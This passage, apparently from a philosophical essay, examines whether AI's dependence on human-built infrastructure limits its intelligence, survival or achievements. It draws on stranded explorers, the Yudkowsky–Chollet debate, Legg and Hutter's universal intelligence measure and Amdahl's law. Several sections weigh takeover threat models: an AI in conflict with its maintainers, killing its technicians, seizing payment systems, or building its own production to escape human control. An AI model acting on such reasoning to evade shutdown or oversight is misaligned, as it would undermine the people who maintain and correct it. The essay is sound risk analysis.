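None of these examples is decisive. A community that can't explain a practice may have forgotten its inventor's explanation. A child who assumes that adults know more about boxes may also be sensible to copy every step. A detailed record of an invention would be better evidence, and Boyd and colleagues describe one. In 1824 a Greenland hunter called Jens Reimer wanted to stop his kayak from veering off course while he aimed a gun. He tried trailing a line behind it, which failed. He then imitated a ship's rudder by fixing a wooden plate to the stern, but this worked poorly. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline because the workmanship embarrassed them. The hidden plates kept the kayaks steady. Over the next fifty years hunters improved the design in small steps.

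Reimer reasoned about the problem, and the solution came from other people's bashfulness. Many inventions may have a similar history. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (2025) describes learning as almost always partly social and partly individual. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* supports the cultural niche hypothesis, but it also gives individual intelligence an important role as the source of the variations that people then select. The debate is not over, and *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 review, still lists the cultural niche hypothesis as one of several explanations of human evolution.

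Pinker and his critics agree on the main point for the niche objection, which is that people depend on knowledge they did not discover themselves. They disagree about how much of that knowledge a clever mind could rebuild alone. Pinker's view implies that it could rebuild a fair amount, while the view of Boyd and colleagues implies that it could rebuild very little.

### The analogy as an argument

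The comparison between humans and AI can now take the form of an argument:

1. Humans depend on an environment that they inherited and that other people built.
2. Humans are nonetheless powerful, and dangerous to other species.

Conclusion: dependence of this kind does not by itself prevent power or danger.

Evidence from anthropology supports the first premise, if "environment" includes skills and teachers as well as objects. Human intelligence also depends on physical surroundings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that almost any human plan would quickly fail in the deep sea, interstellar space or the middle of the sky. On the second premise, Critch and Krueger (2020) note in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that other animals cannot contend with the expansion of human industry.

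Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, uses a shorter version of the argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). François Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that intelligence always belongs to a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He concluded that nobody could build a machine that would rapidly become far more intelligent than everything around it. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are also part of a larger system, and that this "didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps".

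This form of argument can refute a universal claim, because one counterexample is enough. Humanity is a counterexample to the claim that nothing can be dangerous if it relies on surroundings that others built. The third premise of the niche objection, that a system which can do nothing without people's upkeep is no serious danger to people, gets its appeal largely from that claim.

The argument gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous. A dishwasher depends on plumbing, electricity and someone to load it, and it is harmless. Since some dependent things are dangerous and others are not, AI's dependence does not settle whether it is dangerous. Anyone who claims that it is still has to show that it will have certain abilities and goals, as Carlsmith tries to do.

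A strict critic can also object that the argument's two premises are about different things. The explorers show that an individual human is dependent, but humanity as a whole has the power over other species. One person rarely endangers a species, and humanity does not rely on anyone else to repair its roads. The comparison works better between one AI system and one person, or between a large population of AI systems and a society. But then the differences between the human niche and the AI niche start to matter, and a defender of the niche objection could use at least five of them.

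### Who does the upkeep

People collectively maintain their own niche by growing food, mending tools and teaching children. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* describes how humans also arrange the places where they learn, so that children grow up surrounded by organised information. Humans inherited much of their niche from people who have died and can no longer withdraw it, whereas an AI system's niche depends on living people who could stop working at any time.

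This difference is the most important, and it revives the survival and shutdown versions of the objection. An AI that killed its technicians would have no one to repair it, and technicians who distrusted an AI could refuse to repair it. The difference does not support the intelligence version, because a system's ability to solve a problem does not depend on who replaces its cooling pump. It does not support the ceiling version either, because an AI can make the same discoveries in a borrowed laboratory as in its own.

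The contrast is less sharp inside human society, where nearly everyone relies on someone else's work. City dwellers don't grow their own food. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that even the social life of foragers encouraged people to specialise in different tasks, and that this specialisation became irreversible. Rulers live on the labour of their subjects, so a group can rely on others for its upkeep and still have power over them. But a ruler who loses that labour can learn basic tasks such as cooking, while no current AI system can rebuild its own power supply.

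### Healing and reproducing

People can heal and reproduce without manufactured parts. If an epidemic kills half of a community, the survivors can restore its numbers in a few generations, but if a data centre loses half its chips, somebody has to make new ones. This difference revives the survival version of the objection, because an AI would need a large manufacturing economy just to stay the same size.

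Machines have an advantage in passing on and preserving knowledge. Yudkowsky observes that every new human has to start learning from scratch, whereas software can copy knowledge directly. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak because the people who could build one died before they had taught enough others. A trained model stored in several places would not lose its skills this way, although it could not use them without a computer to run on.

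The human body also needs particular surroundings. Critch and Krueger list oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperature and pressure among its needs. People have designed machines that work on the seabed, in space and on Mars. These machines don't repair themselves either, but a change in the environment could kill people and leave machines running, at least for a time.

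### Living without infrastructure

For most of human history, people had no power stations, roads or pipes. A defender of the intelligence version can therefore argue that human intelligence works almost anywhere, while an AI is intelligent only in a building that someone has wired for it. The explorers are the best answer to this argument. People without infrastructure still needed a niche, which consisted mostly of what they knew.

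People who lack local knowledge can struggle to survive even in a tropical forest, where humans might expect to feel most at home. In 1854 a party of 27 Americans under Lieutenant Isaac Strain got lost while crossing the Darien region of Panama. The Cuna people lived there comfortably, with canoes, fish traps and spears. Strain's men were experienced in the outdoors, but they could not replace their fishhook when it broke, and they made themselves ill by eating poisonous plants and animals. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides found the rest.

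Some difference between humans and AI still remains. A small band of foragers could make everything it needed from stone, wood, bone and skin, but nobody can make a computer chip that way. The foragers' independence supports the survival version of the objection better than the intelligence version, because it concerns how few people and materials are needed to rebuild a niche from nothing and has little to do with how well anyone thinks.

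The same history counts against the idea that dependence always makes a group weak. Industrial societies rely on far more infrastructure than foragers did, and they are also far more powerful. The power stations and factories they depend on also give them the means to change the world.

### Learning to do without

Someone who loses modern tools can learn to live with simpler ones. If an AI cannot do the same, that gives new support to the intelligence version of the objection, which treats coping with new surroundings as the mark of real intelligence. But human adaptability is less impressive than this contrast suggests, because people are very good at relearning from teachers and rather poor at it on their own. Franklin's men had about two years to learn to live off King William Island and failed, and the Polar Inuit went without kayaks for forty years although they knew what a kayak was.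 Amundsen learned quickly because the Netsilik taught him.

People do have one clear advantage, which is more time to adapt. A hungry explorer can keep thinking and trying things for weeks, whereas a server without electricity stops before it can learn anything about its new situation. But this difference comes from the server's lack of energy reserves. An AI in a robot with a large battery would have some time to learn, and how well it used that time would depend on its abilities.

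Whether an AI can learn without human teachers is a separate question that bears on the ceiling version. Yudkowsky's main evidence that it can is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, but AlphaGo Zero learned without any of their games. It played against itself and within three days was far better than any human. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system could not also surpass people at scientific reasoning. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games without handling anything physical. A system learning to build kayaks or chips would have to try things with real materials, which takes longer and uses tools that people control.

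Chollet pointed to children who grew up without human company and who, he said, never acquired language or other human behaviour afterwards. He took this as evidence that intelligence comes largely from culture. Yudkowsky replied that nearly all human children have grown up around other people, so evolution did not equip them to develop without company. He argued that engineers could design a mind that needs less from its surroundings, much as they build cars with wheels, which no animal has. His reply shows that other minds need not follow the human pattern, but it doesn't show that anyone has built a mind that can do without human culture. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

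### Maintainers who may be opponents

The people who maintain a person's surroundings are usually not that person's enemies. Warnings about AI, however, describe a conflict between AI systems and the humans who maintain them. This difference restores much of the force of the shutdown version of the objection, because opponents, unlike indifferent suppliers, have a motive to cut off supplies. It also adds a requirement to the survival version, since an AI in such a conflict would need its maintainers to keep working as well as stay alive.

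The stranded explorers come closer to this situation than humanity as a whole does. At Cooper's Creek, John King depended completely on the Yandruwandha, whose land he had entered. They could have stopped feeding him at any time, and he had no power over them. If every dependent party were in his position, the objection would be nearly right. But English settlers at Jamestown, Virginia, founded in 1607, relied on maize from the Powhatan people in their early years, and within four decades they had broken Powhatan power in the region. However, the settlers also got supplies by ship from England, so their hosts could not starve them out for good.

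Critch and Krueger point out that a virus can destroy a large animal as a side effect of copying itself, although it has no general intelligence. The virus can make copies only by using the animal's own cells, and the animal's immune system tries to stop it. Unlike an animal, which cannot simply switch off its cells, people can switch off a computer if they know which one. Whether an AI was more like King or the virus would depend on how soon its maintainers recognised it as an opponent, and on how much they would lose by withdrawing their work.

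## Does failing outside its own environment show that a system is not intelligent?

Supporters of the intelligence version can accept that people also depend on their surroundings and still defend their conclusion by arguing that every mind is a specialist in its own niche. On this view, an AI that excels in a data centre is a specialist in the work people bring to data centres, and we can infer little from its success there about how it would do elsewhere.

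### Each mind fits its niche

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who builds robots that learn somewhat as infants do, makes the best case for this view in *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), Eppe's interview with him. Oudeyer argues that evolution has fitted each species' intelligence to the problems of its own niche. Ants live in extreme climates and chemical conditions that people handle badly, and some animals rely on smell in places where eyes are useless. He sees no natural way to rank these abilities. He says human intelligence "is not general at all", because people are very bad at many problems. He rejects the idea of artificial general intelligence for similar reasons and prefers to talk about "human-like intelligence".

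Oudeyer thinks the human niche is unusual because it keeps changing. Ants have a rich social life too, but they have no culture that changes from one generation to the next. Children have to keep learning new words, new tools and the rules of new games. He says any machine would have to cope with the same rapid change to be intelligent in the human world.

A supporter of the niche objection can turn this into an argument:

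1. Each kind of intelligence fits the niche in which it developed.
2. The human niche keeps changing, so human intelligence is largely an ability to adapt.
3. Engineers keep an AI's niche steady, so an AI has no need to adapt.

Conclusion: AI lacks the adaptability that makes human intelligence so powerful.

Oudeyer does not draw this conclusion, and the argument's third premise is doubtful. Engineers keep a data centre's temperature and voltage steady, but don't control what users ask. A language model receives questions and documents that nobody prepared it for, and GPT-6 Astra had to work out the rules of unfamiliar games for itself.

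Oudeyer's view also counts against the intelligence version. When Eppe asks whether something could be intelligent without social interaction, Oudeyer answers that some animals have little social life and are still "extremely intelligent" relative to their own environment. If so, it is normal for intelligent beings to fail outside their niche, and an AI's failure outside its own cannot show that it lacks intelligence.

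### The octopus and the no-free-lunch theorem

In the 2017 essay that Yudkowsky answered, Chollet argued along similar lines against the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they far surpass people. He asked readers to imagine a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He pointed out that a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head.

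Chollet also cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which states that no problem-solving method can do better than random chance on average across all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that two players see two coin flips and have to guess the third. One always guesses that the third flip will match the second, and the other always guesses that it will differ. If all eight possible sequences of three flips are equally likely, each player is right in exactly four of them. Any other method does equally well, because each opening pair is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another.

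Chollet concluded that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that we can understand a problem-solving method only in relation to a specific problem, and that the human mind is specialised in the problem of being human. If he is right, an AI cannot become generally intelligent either.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but denies that it matters here, because it gives equal weight to every possible world, including those in which the past is no guide to the future. Someone who gave equal weight to every sequence of coin flips would see a thousand heads in a row and still expect tails half the time, and would lose a lot of money betting that way in the actual world. The actual world is orderly, and a method can do well across a huge range of its problems without doing well in worlds that have no order.

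Readers argued over the same point in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of Chollet's essay. One defended him by arguing that most possible problems can be solved only by trying every answer, so human minds must be highly specialised. Another replied that it is silly to call an AI unintelligent for failing in a completely random universe. The two claims are compatible, because people specialise in problems with some order to them, and those include nearly every problem that anyone cares about.

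### A ladder of generality

Yudkowsky uses coin flips to show how one method can be more general than another. The simplest method in his example always gives heads a probability of 0.73. This is the best forecast if the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, but the method never improves if the coin behaves differently.

A more general method is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with no opinion about the coin and learns from the flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability that it gives to heads on the next flip is:

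(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Before any flips, the probability of heads is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, which leaves a probability of 1/6 for tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails it is about 2/3.

Laplace's rule uses only the number of heads and tails so far, not their order. If the coin strictly alternates, the rule's forecast stays close to 1/2 forever, but a person soon notices the pattern and predicts the next flip with near certainty.

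The table shows the probability of heads on the next flip after 100 flips that came out exactly as expected. The figures for the person are rough.

| Method | Coin lands heads 73% of the time | Coin lands heads 7% of the time | Coin alternates, tails due next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guess | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Person | about 0.7 | about 0.1 | close to 0 |

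Each method handles more kinds of coin than the one above it, with little loss in performance. With the first coin, the fixed guess is right from the start, while Laplace's rule needs a few dozen flips to get close. Yudkowsky adds that this delay matters only if the first few flips are very important to survival. That exception matters for a stranded explorer, who may well die before learning how to survive in the new environment.

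The most general method in this comparison is Solomonoff induction, an ideal that considers every pattern a computer program could produce and favours those that short programs can produce. It would be more general than a person, but no real machine could carry out all the computation it needs.

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to the octopus. The part of the human brain that controls movement might be like the fixed guess, unable to learn a new body at all. Or it might be like Laplace's rule with a head start of 72 heads and 26 tails, which would begin by estimating a 0.73 chance of heads and drop to 0.13 after another 1,000 flips with only 70 heads. Nobody knows which comparison is closer. But even if the brain cannot learn to control a new body directly, he expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, since people learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. The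 brain in Chollet's example might fail because its wiring does not match the octopus's limbs, and that would be little evidence of how well it reasons.

His other example is the Moon, where people can walk and octopuses cannot. He attributes this to humans solving more general problems. But the astronauts wore suits that thousands of other people had designed and made, and they would have died in minutes without them. Their success shows that humans have a remarkable ability to work out how to take a niche with them, not that a human can survive without one.

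In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, dismissed the idea of general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and today's large AI models could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

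LeCun and his co-authors later objected to definitions of artificial general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence* summarises their argument that a definition claiming true generality conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem, while one that stops at human abilities isn't general. This is a fair complaint about the word "general". Hassabis's answer is about what a system could learn with unlimited resources. Neither argument shows how much a particular AI could do in a month on existing computers.

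### Adding up every environment

If intelligence comes in degrees of generality, it might be possible to measure it. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known measure. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

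The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
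- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Since the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to the measure.

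A made-up example with only two environments shows how the formula works. Suppose a simple coin game takes 3 bits to describe, so its weight is 1/8, and chess takes 10 bits, so its weight is 1/1,024. A basic learning program has an expected reward of 0.9 in the coin game and 0 in chess. A chess computer has an expected reward of 0.1 in the coin game and 1 in chess. The last column of the table shows the result of swapping the two weights.

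| Agent | Coin game | Chess | Score | Score with weights exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic learner | 0.9 | 0 | 0.113 | 0.001 |
| Chess computer | 0.1 | 1 | 0.013 | 0.125 |

Neither agent has changed, but the ranking has reversed. Leaving one of the two environments out would also settle the ranking.

Using their own weights, Legg and Hutter reach a similar result for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. They place it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. They also suspect, with less confidence, that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain processes information from human sense organs. The measure therefore might not show that AI is less intelligent than humans.

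The measure also gives little reason to judge a system by a single failure. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player wins the note only by answering "Yes". A sensible player soon says "Yes" every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who gives that answer. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive, even though "Yes" was the better choice on the evidence.

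### Who chooses the weights?

Weighting environments by complexity is not fully neutral, because complexity depends on the language used to write the programs that describe them. In theoretical work, choosing a language means choosing a "universal Turing machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. An environment with a short description on one machine may need a long one on another. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple.

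Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on the original measure. They proved that with a different universal machine AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any policy a computer can carry out can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. One of their constructions puts great weight on an environment that gives zero reward for ever to an agent that departs from one chosen policy. The best plan there is usually to follow that policy, however foolish it is. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

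These machines are contrived, and a defender of the measure could ask for a natural one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers one way to choose it, by requiring that it and some reference machine can imitate each other with short programs, but somebody then has to choose the reference machine.

Other critics object to the weights themselves. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that nearly all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The definition is also hard to turn into a test because no computer can calculate K exactly, as Legg and Veness explain in *An Approximation of the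 Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

The formula is still useful because it makes assumptions explicit. Anyone who calls an AI unintelligent for failing outside its niche has to explain why environments outside that niche deserve a large weight.

### Many goals and no single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep the idea behind the measure but drop the single score. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. It has a huge number of dimensions, one for every combination of goal and environment, and they argue that any way of adding these up is arbitrary. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another, equally plausible one.

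On this definition, humans have general intelligence even though their plans would fail almost everywhere in the universe. Even where they live comfortably, people can't do many tasks, such as calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that criticising a language model's server for failing in a desert without power is like a dolphin criticising people for their poor skills in the sea. They accept that chess computers and driverless cars are much narrower than humans on almost any plausible measure, but they object to treating the places and tasks that people happen to favour as the standard for everyone.

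The comparison with the dolphin isn't exact, because a server without power stops running altogether. But this makes the desert an even worse test of intelligence. An unconscious person can't solve problems either, but that doesn't mean the person is unintelligent when awake.

Yudkowsky's ladder need not be arbitrary, even if no scale is fair. A system that does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some is more capable, however the environments are weighted. Laplace's rule nearly meets this standard against the fixed guess, since it loses only briefly and only with coins that land heads about 73 per cent of the time. The weights matter when each system is better at something. This is true of people and current AI systems, so a general ranking of the two will depend on who chooses the tests.

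Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by altering it in ways that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that the programs are responding consistently to real features of the images that humans can't detect, though some critics take the errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool people in equally absurd ways, and nobody treats them as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

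The same reasoning limits what anyone can claim from an AI's successes. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go along with a range of other abilities, but this may not hold for a machine with a different design. A model that excels at mathematics might still be hopeless at running a factory. Those who warn about AI therefore can't infer from a few high scores that a system could outwit people at everything, nor can sceptics rule it out because of a few odd failures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect future systems to remain weaker than humans in some ways, even if they become extremely capable across a wide range of tasks.

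### Danger in the environments that exist

Some sceptics use the lack of a single scale of intelligence as an argument against AI risk. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence is a free lunch* lists several objections by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, including that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension, and that neither humans nor AIs have general-purpose minds. A machine could be dangerous even if both claims are true. No single scale ranks all athletes fairly either, but a heavyweight boxer can still injure a marathon runner, more easily in a ring than on an open road.

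For questions about danger, an environment matters to the extent that a system could do harm there or gain the means to do harm elsewhere. Deserts and the deep sea matter little by that standard, while computer networks, laboratories, banks and power grids matter a great deal. People have already equipped many of these places for software. An AI that could take control of a country's payment systems would be a serious threat even if it couldn't navigate physical spaces.

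Any harm such an AI did to people would be the same whether or not it deserved to be called intelligent. When critics say that a machine might perform well without understanding anything, Legg and Hutter similarly answer that what matters in practice is "how well something works".

The intelligence version does raise one point that matters for risk, because environments can change during a conflict. People who discovered an attack would change passwords, disconnect networks and withdraw permissions. A system that worked only under the conditions its engineers had arranged would soon be stuck. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until its engineers stepped in. To test how far newer systems share this weakness, researchers can change the conditions partway through a task and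 measure how quickly the systems recover.

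## Does reliance on civilisation cap what an AI can achieve?

An AI that adapts quickly to changing conditions may still achieve little if its surroundings give it little to work with. The ceiling version of the niche objection is that civilisation as a whole limits AI in this way, so an AI cannot get far ahead of the society that supplies its knowledge and tools, however intelligent it is.

### Chip designers on a desert island

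*Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, argues that people who worry about AI treat intelligence as a property of single minds, when much of it lies in a civilisation and its culture. One of his examples is *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways. The group includes a brilliant professor who makes a radio out of coconuts, yet they never manage to build a boat. Ceglowski says that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would likewise need centuries to make microchips again.

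He gives no calculation for his estimate of centuries, but the designers would certainly be stuck for a very long time. They know how to design a circuit, while other people know how to purify silicon or build the machines that print the circuit onto it. They would be like Franklin's crew in the Arctic, with far more to reinvent.

The island is the wrong test for a deployed AI, though, because it removes the resources such an AI has. A language model has already learned from a large part of what people have written. It can look up more and, with its owner's permission, buy goods, hire people and order laboratory tests. Intel's designers succeed at Intel even though they would fail on the island, and AI companies put their systems to work in places much more like Intel. The island test would matter for an AI that had lost civilisation, for instance by destroying it, which is the case the survival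 version covers.

Ceglowski also expects an AI to develop at a human pace. He argues that intelligent beings need a childhood, and that cleverer species have longer ones. He thinks we might have to look after the first AI for decades, because it will have only people to learn from and learning about the real world means watching things that take seconds or longer. Language models, however, learn mainly from stored text, which computers process far faster than a child can listen, and engineers can copy a trained model so that each copy skips the childhood. His argument still has some force for skills that nobody has recorded, which a machine would have to learn by trying things in real time.

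### Chollet's essay

Chollet's 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, turns the same idea into a longer argument. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes its main passages before disputing them, and Yudkowsky answers it almost line by line. The part about civilisation runs roughly as follows:

1. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematical notation and other people. A researcher's own thinking may matter no more to a discovery than one transistor matters to a chip.
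2. Circumstances limit what people achieve more than brainpower does. Otherwise people with exceptional IQs would already have exceptional power over the world.
3. Billions of human brains have come and gone, and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself. Only civilisation can do that, and it takes a long time.
4. Civilisation has been improving its own tools for thousands of years, but its progress is roughly linear, because bottlenecks, diminishing returns and opposition keep slowing it down.

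Conclusion: AI systems will contribute to civilisation's progress without suddenly racing ahead of it.

Chollet accepts that civilisation may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any one person, so his conclusion is about how quickly AI will improve. If he is right, people will have time to notice what AI systems are becoming and to respond, but the systems might still become very powerful.

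### What human geniuses show

In a reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky disputes the second step by pointing out how similar human brains are. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. The small differences among humans are therefore little evidence of what a very different mind could do, just as the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build rockets doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon.

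This is a good answer to the claim that human variation sets a limit, but it doesn't show that a much larger or faster mind would gain much power. The comparison with chimpanzees is also weaker support for Yudkowsky's argument than it seems, because some of the gap between the species consists of the inherited culture that Chollet is writing about. People reached the Moon after centuries of accumulated science, and in the study by Herrmann and colleagues, small children did no better than chimpanzees on physical problems.

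Chollet has since suggested another kind of limit. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes him comparing gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder, which hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. Even if intelligence has such a limit, we would need a separate reason to think humans are close to it. A mind at the limit could still achieve more by running faster or in more copies.

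Crivello argues that progress is limited by a shortage of exceptional people. Einstein worked in a patent office while many professors had more time and better libraries, and Newton made some of his greatest discoveries at home in the countryside during a plague. These cases are hand-picked, though, and Leibniz invented calculus independently of Newton, which suggests that the mathematics of the time had made the discovery possible for more than one person.

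Crivello's better point, that AI systems can be copied, weakens the third step. A company with a brilliant AI system can run as many copies as it has computers for, which no one can do with a brilliant researcher. What individual human brains have achieved is a poor guide to what all those copies could design together.

However, adding more minds doesn't always make a group much more capable. Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, led by four chess masters, who coordinated their moves in an online forum. He blames slow human speech, and expects a machine to share information among its parts far more efficiently. But players can't divide a chess move into specialised jobs as engineers can divide the design of a chip, so the game probably makes human cooperation look worse than it is. Copies of one AI system might also share blind spots.

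### AlphaGo Zero and the cost of practice

Yudkowsky thinks Chollet's case needs the general premise that if civilisation has worked hard on a problem, no single system can get much further on its own. His main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed every human Go player after three days of playing against itself. Less than two years earlier, a more complicated version had started from a huge collection of human games. Yudkowsky doubts that even von Neumann could have worked out Go strategy alone and then beaten the best players.

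AlphaGo Zero refutes the general premise that a system cannot surpass the people it physically depends on. People designed the program, made its chips and paid for its electricity, yet it went far beyond what they knew about Go.

Yudkowsky extends the argument from Go to science by saying that civilisation also taught itself through a kind of self-play, with no outside teacher. But this took thousands of years, partly because people had to practise on real crops, metals and diseases. Unlike a Go program, a chemist has no perfect simulation to practise on, has to pay for materials, and may not get a clear result.

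Other fields lie between Go and chemistry. A computer can often check a mathematical proof or test software in seconds, so AI systems can practise these skills quickly, but it may take years to find out whether a medical treatment or an economic policy worked. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that AI can surpass accumulated human knowledge where practice is quick and results are clear, and much weaker evidence elsewhere.

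### Building its own production

Chollet wrote that software's usefulness is limited because it is only one part of a larger economy. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine an AI that can find a protein that folds into any shape it wants. He thinks it could design its own biological machinery, move on to more durable materials, and build machines that copy themselves. At that point it would need very little from the human economy.

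This is the weakest of his replies, because it assumes the ability that is in dispute. Designing a protein on a computer is one step towards an industry. Someone also has to make the protein, test it, and learn how to produce it in quantity. At first, all this would happen in laboratories that people own. An AI might do each step well and still take years to finish.

Yudkowsky's example shows that the ceiling might be temporary. If an AI's achievements depend on human production, the limit lasts only as long as people control that production, and Chollet gives no reason why their control must be permanent. How soon people could lose that control depends mainly on progress in robotics and automated factories.

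### Is civilisation's progress linear?

Chollet supports his fourth step by saying physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky and Crivello reply that the world economy has grown exponentially. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that science has advanced at a steady pace in recent times, but blames this on human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect to slow down a single AI.

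The two sides are measuring different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that, in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady technological growth has required more and more research effort because new ideas become harder to find. Chollet is therefore right about diminishing returns, but the pace of progress also depends on how much research effort a society can supply, and AI could increase that supply.

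The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes an intermediate position in his response to Chollet's essay. He agrees that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, and cites the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he disagrees with Chollet about the pace of science, which he thinks has been accelerating because scientists use each advance to make the next. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build better computers, which physicists use to run simulations. He grants that a large population of simulated people, even of average ability, would speed up discovery if they thought faster than we do, but he expects most of the acceleration to come from better tools. He also sees a real chance that one of our technologies will eventually destroy us.

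Barak's view makes the ceiling version less reassuring. If AI becomes one of the tools that accelerate science, civilisation will advance faster. An AI could then stay close to the general level of technology while that level rose too quickly for governments to keep up.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The parts of a project that an AI can't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can run. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on analysis and programming and 10 spent waiting for samples to grow in a laboratory. If an AI does the analysis and programming 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 days. The samples still take 10 days, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is about 9.2 times faster. Even if the AI finished its part instantly, the project would run only 10 times faster.

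Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If *u* is the share of the original time that doesn't speed up, and the rest becomes *k* times faster, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*) / *k*)

The table shows how many times faster the whole project runs.

| Share of time that stays slow | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
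| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Once the AI is fast, making it faster adds very little unless the slow share of the work also shrinks. This is the best mathematical support for the ceiling version of the objection, and it explains why a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person would not necessarily achieve a million times as much.

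Yudkowsky allows for some of this. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who get no faster computers, and guesses that progress might speed up only 50 times. By Amdahl's law, that would require *u*, the share of the original time taken up by waiting for computers and everything else that doesn't speed up, to be about 1.9 per cent. That seems low for a field that relies heavily on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and other work apart from final training runs. Yudkowsky answers that the researchers would choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

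Even a low limit on what an AI can achieve can allow a lot of change. If all scientific research ran 10 times faster, a century's discoveries would arrive in a decade. Yudkowsky warns against inferring that something is harmless because it has a limit, and gives the example of a supernova, which is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

### How the slow share shrinks

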